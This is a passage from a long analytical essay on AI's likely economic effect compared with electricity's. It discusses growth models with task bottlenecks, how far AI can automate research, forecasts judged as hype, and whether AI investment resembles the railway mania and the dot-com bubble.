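Other models produce very fast growth by assuming that AI will soon be able to do everything. Cunningham summarises one by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which full automation within 20 years raises growth to about 18% a year and cuts wages by about 85%. In Epoch AI's GATE model, growth reaches 30% a year by 2035 under the standard assumptions. But that model assumes a planner makes the best investments for society. This would have meant spending about $25 trillion on AI in 2025, roughly 30 times what the United States now spends on data centres in a year. Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, said he didn't expect American growth to average 30% over the following decade.

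### The bottleneck reply

Many economists reply that output depends on the tasks that remain slow, which Charles Jones calls "weak links". A desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times as productive. Computers can do certain calculations almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which ones are worth doing.

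The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily the economy can replace one kind of task with another. Suppose labour is the only input, and AI makes tasks that account for a share s of all costs completely free. The people who did them move to the remaining tasks. If σ is below one:

new output ÷ old output = (1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))

In a restaurant kitchen, for example, half the cooks might chop and half fry. If a machine takes over the chopping for free, the choppers can start frying. When every dish needs the same mix of both, σ is close to zero and the kitchen makes twice as many meals. If the kitchen can also switch to dishes with more chopped food and less frying, it gains more. With σ at 0.5, output is four times the original, but it is still finite because chopped vegetables can't completely replace the frying.

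The table applies the formula to different shares. Its last column uses the version from *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), which assumes that people whose tasks become free don't move to other work.

| Share of costs that becomes free | σ close to 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, nobody moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| 33% | 1.5 times | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
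| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 10 times | 27 | 100 | 2.7 |
| 99% | 100 times | 720 | 10,000 | 7.2 |

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so making all of it free would barely increase output. Jones and Tonetti calculate that even infinitely productive AI in half of all paid work, which accounts for about a third of GDP, would raise output by just under a fifth. Conversable Economist uses this result to argue that AI's effect on growth will be modest for a decade or two.

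That calculation suits the short run, when former accountants can't yet work as electricians, but its estimate is too low for the long run, because people eventually change jobs. At the same elasticity, the gain from eliminating a third of costs rises from 19% to 78% if all displaced workers move to other jobs and have the equipment they need. This argument for modest growth therefore depends largely on workers being slow to change occupations.

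The formula also implies large effects if AI can do nearly everything. Even with σ close to zero, output would rise tenfold if AI made the tasks behind 90% of costs free. Spread over 50 years, this would add 4.7 percentage points a year to growth, more than twice the usual American rate. Most of the gain comes in the later stages of automation. When σ is 0.5, automating the tasks behind the first 50% of costs multiplies output by 4, and going from 50% to 90% multiplies it by a further 25.

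Nobody knows the elasticity precisely. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, and Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, noting that published estimates range from below one to above one. At one or above, there are no bottlenecks in this sense, and making even one task infinitely cheap would make output infinite. Jones and Tonetti take this as a reason to think the true figure is below one.

### What happens when automation feeds back into research?

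Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation speeds up research and research leads to more automation. In one run, machines improve as fast as they have across American private business since 1950. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. The figures below come from their March 2026 draft, and they have changed some of their estimates between drafts.

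| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth in income per person | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Income compared with constant growth | 13% higher in 2060 | infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

The private business version makes AI look much like earlier technology. Growth rises so slowly that for the next 75 years it hardly matters whether machines will eventually do every task or only 97% of them. After that, growth becomes explosive if machines can do everything, but if people must always do the last 3%, it eventually slows to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to get better at those tasks.

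In the computer industry version, growth of almost 10% a year would double incomes about every seven years, a far larger effect than electricity had. Jones and Tonetti call the explosion "notably slow" because income doesn't become infinite until about 2060, but it would probably seem fast to people living through it.

The choice between the versions matters more than the details of either. Jones and Tonetti estimate that automation was crucial even before AI. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, at least 87% of later growth in total factor productivity would have been lost. To date this automation, they asked ChatGPT to list tasks and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in different years, a measurement they call "heroic". Halving the automation rate ChatGPT reported would reduce the estimated advantage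 of machines in private business from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

A longer history also can't show how quickly AI will automate work that older machines couldn't do. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously economists take weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario of the version it discusses, because it assumes automation will happen earlier. Both sides can use the same formula and reach very different forecasts if they assume different dates for automating the last few tasks.

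Davidson and colleagues similarly find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in their model if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. A bottleneck task limits growth only until machines can do it too, so the important question is how long the hardest tasks will take to automate. Jones and Tonetti's examples include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Robots may learn to do the rewiring, but people may prefer a human for the other two even if a machine could do them.

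### Coyle and the price of light

Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, makes a different argument from history in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). She argues that a transformative technology becomes so cheap that it shrinks as a share of the economy. Her best example comes from William Nordhaus's research on light. In the middle of the nineteenth century, a worker needed about three hours of work to pay for an hour of good reading light. By the late twentieth century, it took less than half a second.

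The working time needed to buy light fell by a factor of more than 20,000, yet people didn't spend all their income on it. Electricity generation is only about 2% of British GDP, and printing is 0.5%. Coyle calls such technologies both fundamental and unimportant, because the economy couldn't work without them but they no longer drive growth. Growth comes from problems that people still want solved. As AI makes many cognitive services cheap, she expects more of the economy's value to come from human relationships and trust.

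The bottleneck model gives the same result. Better AI eventually adds little to output if it keeps making the same tasks cheaper. Suppose half of all spending goes on tasks AI can do, σ is 0.5, and AI cuts the cost of those tasks by 99%. Their share of spending falls from 50% to about 9%, while output per person more than triples. If their cost then falls by another 99%, output rises by only 19%.

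A small share of GDP is therefore no evidence that a technology had a small effect, and Coyle doesn't claim that it is. Her argument works best against the idea that a booming AI industry will itself account for most future growth, and is less convincing as a reason to expect AI's contribution to fade as electricity's did. Better lamps couldn't take over teaching or drug design, but AI may take over whatever tasks are still expensive. If it can also help solve Coyle's unsolved problems, cheap AI could keep growth high even as spending on AI shrinks.

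### How much AI research can AI do?

AI already does much of the routine work of AI research. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, May 2026) argues that AI systems now code well enough to automate a major part of that research. It cites METR's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that AI can complete half the time. This rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026.

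Researchers report large benefits from AI, but few experiments have measured them. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) cites two estimates of the increase in productivity, about twofold and fourfold, both based on researchers' reports about their own work. METR advises great caution. Such reports can be wrong, as when programmers in an earlier METR experiment misjudged their own speed. A fourfold gain in coding wouldn't make research four times as fast, because researchers still have to choose experiments and wait for the results.

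Agents can now make progress on AI research tasks whose results are easy to verify. Open-ended research is harder. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes two case studies in which agents received the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing power. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The sample is small, though the judges knew the questions unusually well.

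A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible shows the same difference between carrying out ideas and having them. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* lists four recent improvements that people made with the help of AI. The deeper advances, including a 2024 method called Muon that cut training time by 21%, came from people. In a separate task, an AI system wrote code for a chip, and the code ran over 15% faster than the best human version. The experts who set the task said the AI used a strategy similar to those of the best humans but executed it better.

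Many theoretical models treat a large number of AI researchers as equivalent to a few excellent ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper separates efficiency, which determines how much research AI can do with a given number of chips, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do. Making AI more efficient helps only with the tasks it can already do.

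Faster progress in AI capabilities could mean that AI has begun to speed up AI research, but human breakthroughs can also cause it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, a new method rather than a loop of AI improving AI.

Knowing what AI contributed to each improvement would help settle the question. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of a frontier AI company into more than 60 tasks and rates, from 0 to 5, how far AI has automated each one. The first ratings are Epoch's own judgements. Ratings repeated over several years could show whether AI was taking over choosing research questions as well as coding.

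### From better research to faster growth

Even successful AI research takes time to affect the economy. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, AI makes GDP about a third larger than it would be without AI. Research spending grows in proportion, so research input is also about a third higher. Yet the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger by 2030. If research stayed at the higher level, the stock of ideas would take decades to become about 10% larger than it would be without AI.

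The effect is small because research adds to technology gradually. A 5% increase in research initially raises growth in total factor productivity from 1% a year to 1.05%, and ideas get harder to find as researchers discover more of them.

Korinek and colleagues call their estimate a likely lower bound because faster research can't improve AI in their model, which rules out the feedback loop that produces explosive growth in Davidson and colleagues' model. Anton Korinek is an author of both papers, which differ because the first covers the next few years with AI progress fixed in advance, while the second examines what happens if AI progress speeds up further AI progress.

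In their model, AI also increases research only in line with the whole economy. Research involves more cognitive work than most jobs, so AI could increase it much more. If AI suddenly multiplied research input by ten in every field, the idea production function with a d of 3.1 implies that growth in total factor productivity would jump from 1% a year to 10%, a far larger change than electricity ever produced. But that growth rate would halve once technology had improved by 25%. Unless research input kept growing, technology would end up about twice as good rather than improving ever faster.

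A tenfold increase in research in every field would take much more than software. AI can already run thousands of coding experiments in parallel, but a materials laboratory needs furnaces and samples, and a drug company still needs clinical trials. Software research could therefore speed up years before research in the rest of the economy, and AI models could improve very rapidly while GDP was still growing at an ordinary rate.

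## Is the comparison hype?

Some critics dismiss the whole comparison with electricity as hype because of forecasts of explosive growth. Calling AI hype can mean that it can't do what its makers say, that it will arrive later than they say, that investors will earn less from it than they expect, or that it will matter less to history than electricity did. Any of these claims can be true of a technology even if the others are mostly false.

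| Charge | A technology it fits |
|---|---|
| Capabilities overstated | Penicillin. Many people expected it to cure colds, which it can't, but it was still one of the most important drugs ever made. |
| Timing too early | Chess computers. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. A computer first beat the champion in a match in 1997. |
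| Profits overstated | British railways in the 1840s. Shareholders lost heavily, but the railways transformed transport. |
| Historical importance overstated | The video recorder. It worked, sold well and made money, but nobody ranks it with electricity. |

Evidence for one charge is often weak evidence for another. A fall in Nvidia's share price is some evidence about expected profits, but almost none about whether a model can review a contract.

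### Who benefits from the grandest claims?

AI company leaders make many of the most ambitious forecasts, and they need investors to believe them. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared several of these forecasts with those of its expert panel. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had said in January that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had written in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human by the end of 2025. The average expert gave a 23% chance that AI would match even some of these claims by 2030.

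Musk was wrong. In February 2026 the best AI system could complete only 4% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Amodei's forecast still has a year to run and looks less far-fetched than it did, though "almost all things" would have to include a lot of physical work. In May 2025 he also said AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. American unemployment was 4% in November 2026, its lowest since January 2025, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Part of the latest fall came from people leaving the workforce, and payrolls shrank by 6,000 that month, but unemployment was still far below Amodei's range.

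A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. The belief may also have come before the financial interest, since someone who expects AI to rival the Industrial Revolution is more likely to start an AI company.

The panel showed little sign that people in the industry expect faster progress than other experts do, as they should if financial interest explained their optimism. The institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts with one another across many questions, and only 7.8% of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. But only 20 panel members worked at the five leading AI companies, so a moderate bias among them would be easy to miss. In the Chicago Fed's survey, industry and policy experts did expect faster long-run growth than economists.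 The incentives argument is therefore more convincing against chief executives' public statements than against high expectations across the industry.

### Optimists have often been wrong

People have made similar promises about technologies that disappointed. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Nuclear reactors worked, but they were expensive to build, and that cost made nuclear power much less important than Strauss expected. Today it supplies only about 9% of the world's electricity. AI, by contrast, has been getting cheaper quickly so far. Enthusiasts also made extravagant claims for electricity in the 1880s, and many of those came true, so such claims are poor evidence either way.

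AI researchers have their own history of failed forecasts. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do". In 1985 computers still couldn't reliably recognise a face or follow a conversation.

Simon was confident because in 1956 he and his colleagues had written a program that proved theorems in logic, which few people can do, and he expected that programs would then manage tasks most people find easy. But recognising a cup turned out to be much harder to program than proving a theorem. Anyone who expects AI to master all office work because it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis is reasoning similarly, although today's models can do far more kinds of task than Simon's program could.

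Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists is a more recent example. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in diagnostic radiology, as Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress*. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

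That defence is only partly fair. AI did become very good at reading many kinds of scan, but Hinton had given advice about a whole profession based on one of its tasks. Radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs and discuss the results with other doctors. Hospitals that followed the advice would now be short of staff.

### Sceptics have often been wrong too

In 1965, the same year as Simon's forecast, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote a report for the RAND Corporation that ridiculed chess programs for playing poorly, and two years later he lost a game to one. Dreyfus was broadly right that programs built on explicit rules would struggle with everyday skills, but chess proved a poor example. In 1998 Paul Krugman predicted that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. At the time, computers and communications were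 adding about 1.5 percentage points to annual American productivity growth.

Recent forecasts have been too cautious about mathematics. In 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems. The most sceptical quarter of experts put the chance at 30% or less. By November 2026 AI had helped to settle two of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem. If the 60% is spread evenly over the years to 2040, the median expert gave only about a 5% chance of at least one such solution by November 2026.

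AI models have improved just as quickly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. When the nonprofit ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the leading models scored under 1%. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. The engineers who adapted the set-up deserve some of the credit for the perfect score, but it is still relevant to practical use because businesses can also adapt the software around a model.

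These results make it much harder to argue that AI companies are generally overstating what their models can do. They are weaker evidence that AI is economically important, because neither the ARC puzzle solutions nor the proofs have immediate commercial use. To match electricity's importance, AI has to help with tasks that fill many working hours, and firms have to use it for those tasks.

The same panel did much better at predicting use. In 2025 its median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, up from 4.1% in late 2024. At a constant growth rate, that would mean about 6% by mid-2026, and workers reported 6.3%. Members of the public expected only 10% by 2030, which now looks a little low. Sceptics have therefore been bad at predicting what AI couldn't do, but rather better at predicting that it would spread slowly.

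### Watters's objection to "normal"

Narayanan and Kapoor called AI a normal technology partly to deflate the hype. Audrey Watters, a critic of education technology, objects even to that phrase. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), a talk given on 23 November, she argued that it fits AI into a familiar story in which technology always leads to progress and people have to go along with it. Predictions of doom and of abundance also imply that people have no choice, but she thinks they do.

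Watters draws on *Forces of Production*, in which the historian David Noble describes how corporate and military interests shaped factory automation in America after the Second World War. Noble thought engineers had to satisfy the people in power to practise their profession at all. On this view, the interests of those people, as well as science, helped determine which machines factories ended up with.

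The history of electricity partly supports her. Private companies saw little profit in running power lines to American farms, and in the mid-1930s, half a century after Edison's first sales, only about a tenth of farms had electricity. Most of the rest got it after the federal government began lending to rural cooperatives. Even a technology as useful as electricity reached people partly through political decisions, so comparing AI with it doesn't imply that AI's effects are fixed in advance.

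Watters also denies that AI now works as advertised, and asks what changed between Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 book, *AI Snake Oil*, and their essay the next year. This is her least convincing point. Many products do fall short of their advertising, but the best model now completes 41% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Her argument about choice doesn't depend on AI being useless, though, because a school can keep a technology out of its classrooms even if it works well. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably agree, since they also stress that people can influence how AI is used.

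### Is there an AI bubble?

In a bubble, investors push prices far above what the assets are likely to earn. The worry about AI is partly how companies are paying for it. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report*, published on 26 November 2026, called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one part of the financial system was becoming more likely to spread to others. Financing is circular if, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that then uses the money to buy the chip maker's products, which raises the chip maker's sales without any payment from an outside customer.

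Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that, according to the Bank of England, the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is over twice as much as the year before and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. The off-balance-sheet commitments can include a long lease on a data centre that another company has borrowed money to build, which makes it harder for investors to see how much a cloud company owes. But the Bank credited AI investment with supporting global growth, and found that recent falls in share prices had done little damage to other markets.

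Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, had listed several dangers earlier in the month, including that markets might overvalue AI's returns and that profits might arrive late, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). A company with large debts can go bankrupt waiting for customers, even if it correctly predicted how many there would eventually be.

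AI shares have already lost some of their value. AsiaOne's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and Nasdaq composite goes negative for the year* (2026) reports that on 20 November the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, closed more than 10% below its record of 6 October. Prices then partly recovered. EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq-100, made up largely of technology companies, ended the month about 13% below its October peak but still up about 7% for the year. In another sell-off on 4 December, Nvidia's shares fell 7.8% and the broader Nasdaq composite fell 2.4%.

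The December fall followed news that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, unchanged from two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's target. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) describes a deeper concern about whether AI can produce enough profit and productivity to justify the spending. But some of the causes had little to do with AI's usefulness. Nvidia's chief executive was under scrutiny because some of the company's advanced chips had ended up in China, and candidates who wanted to slow data-centre construction had won seats in the midterm elections.

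Krugman (2026), in *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, judges share prices by dividing the total value of American shares by GDP, which doesn't require a forecast of demand for AI. At the end of September the ratio was well above its dot-com peak, and AI-related companies made up almost half of the S&P 500. Such prices could make sense if AI were about to speed up growth or shift income from workers to shareholders. Krugman accepts both possibilities for the sake of argument, but points out that today's leading AI companies would also have to capture the profits. He doubts they will, because competitors, including Chinese companies that publish their models, offer most of the performance for much less money. He is less sure of this bubble than he was of the housing bubble 20 years ago.

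The history of innovation supports Krugman's argument about who captures the profits. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Customers got most of the rest through lower prices. At that rate, every $100 billion of extra profit from AI would imply $5 trillion of benefits. Fierce competition would hurt AI companies' shareholders, but it could make AI more important to everybody else, just as factories benefited from cheap power whether or not the power company did well.

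### The railway mania and the dot-com crash

British railway shares doubled in price between 1843 and the autumn of 1845. *Railway Mania* attributes this mainly to investors who assumed that a recent improvement in railway profits would last. Investors could also pay in instalments, so they could buy more shares than they had the cash for. In 1846 Parliament approved about 9,500 miles of new line, almost four times the length of the network open the year before. By the end of 1849 an index of railway shares had fallen 64% from its level in the summer of 1845. The novelist Charlotte Brontë, who had invested most of a small inheritance in one railway, lost heavily.

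Companies never built about a third of the approved railway lines, but the British network still grew from about 2,500 miles in 1845 to about 10,000 in the early 1860s. Railways made their largest measured contribution to British productivity growth in 1850–1870, after shareholders had taken their losses.

The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko estimates that investment in the railway mania totalled 15 to 20% of Britain's annual GDP. American spending on data centres and their equipment is now about 2.5% of GDP a year, so at that pace it would take six to eight years to match that.

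Some economists argue that a boom and crash can happen without a bubble, since share prices can fall because a technology is succeeding. While few people use the technology, its failure would hurt only its own investors, who can protect themselves by owning other shares too. Once the whole economy depends on it, its failure would also hurt those other shares, so investors pay less for shares in the technology. Campbell and Turner (2010), in *'The Greatest Bubble in History'*, tested this explanation with daily railway share prices from 1843 to 1850 and found little evidence for it.

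The dot-com crash was worse for investors. The Nasdaq composite fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and didn't regain its peak until 2015. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value, and many smaller internet companies failed. Yet the crash came in the middle of America's computer-driven productivity boom of 1995–2004. Investors who bought at the peak could have been right about the internet's importance and still lost money.

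| | Railway mania | Dot-com crash | AI shares by 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 1845 | March 2000 | October 2026 |
| Fall in share index | 64% in about four years | 78% in two and a half years | 13% in under two months |
| Technology's contribution to productivity growth, points a year | 0.26 (1850–1870) | 1.50 (1995–2004) | not yet clear |

Investment manias don't always end in losses. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes a British railway mania in the 1830s that was wildly speculative but still made money for investors. It involved about half as much investment as the mania of the 1840s. People who bought railway shares in 1845 therefore had a recent example of sceptics being wrong.

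An AI crash could leave less behind than the railway crash did. Tracks last for decades, and later companies could use the fibre-optic cables that telecommunications firms laid in the 1990s. AI chips go out of date within several years. A company that spends $100 billion on chips with a useful life of five years has to earn $20 billion a year to recover their cost, before paying for electricity or staff. Still, the buildings, power connections and trained models would remain useful.

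### When do bubbles form?

In their 2019 book *Bubbles and Crashes*, Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch of the University of Maryland compare new technologies that had bubbles, such as aviation and radio, with others that didn't, such as lasers, which still became a large business. They argue that a bubble is more likely if nobody knows how a technology will make money and investors can buy shares in "pure plays", companies that depend almost entirely on that technology. Inexperienced investors and a persuasive story about the future make a bubble more likely still.

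AI fits most of this description. The Bank of England stresses how uncertain the link is between AI investment and future earnings. Investors can also buy more pure plays, companies whose main business is AI, than before. One of them, Anthropic, first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, in the largest such offering ever. The shares fell 8.5% the next day but stayed above their initial price of $83. The comparison with electricity is itself a persuasive story, because even someone who can't value a data centre can easily understand what it would have meant to own a share of electricity in 1890.

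The role of inexperienced investors is less certain, even in the best-known cases. *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) disputes the common belief that the mania's victims were mostly naive amateurs. If experienced investors were caught up in it too, the large number of professionals investing in AI today is not very reassuring.

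Goldfarb and Kirsch's conditions help predict whether investors will overpay for a technology, not whether it will matter. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America, one of the most popular investments of the 1920s, lost more than 90% of their value in the crash that began in 1929. But by the end of the 1930s, most American homes had a radio.
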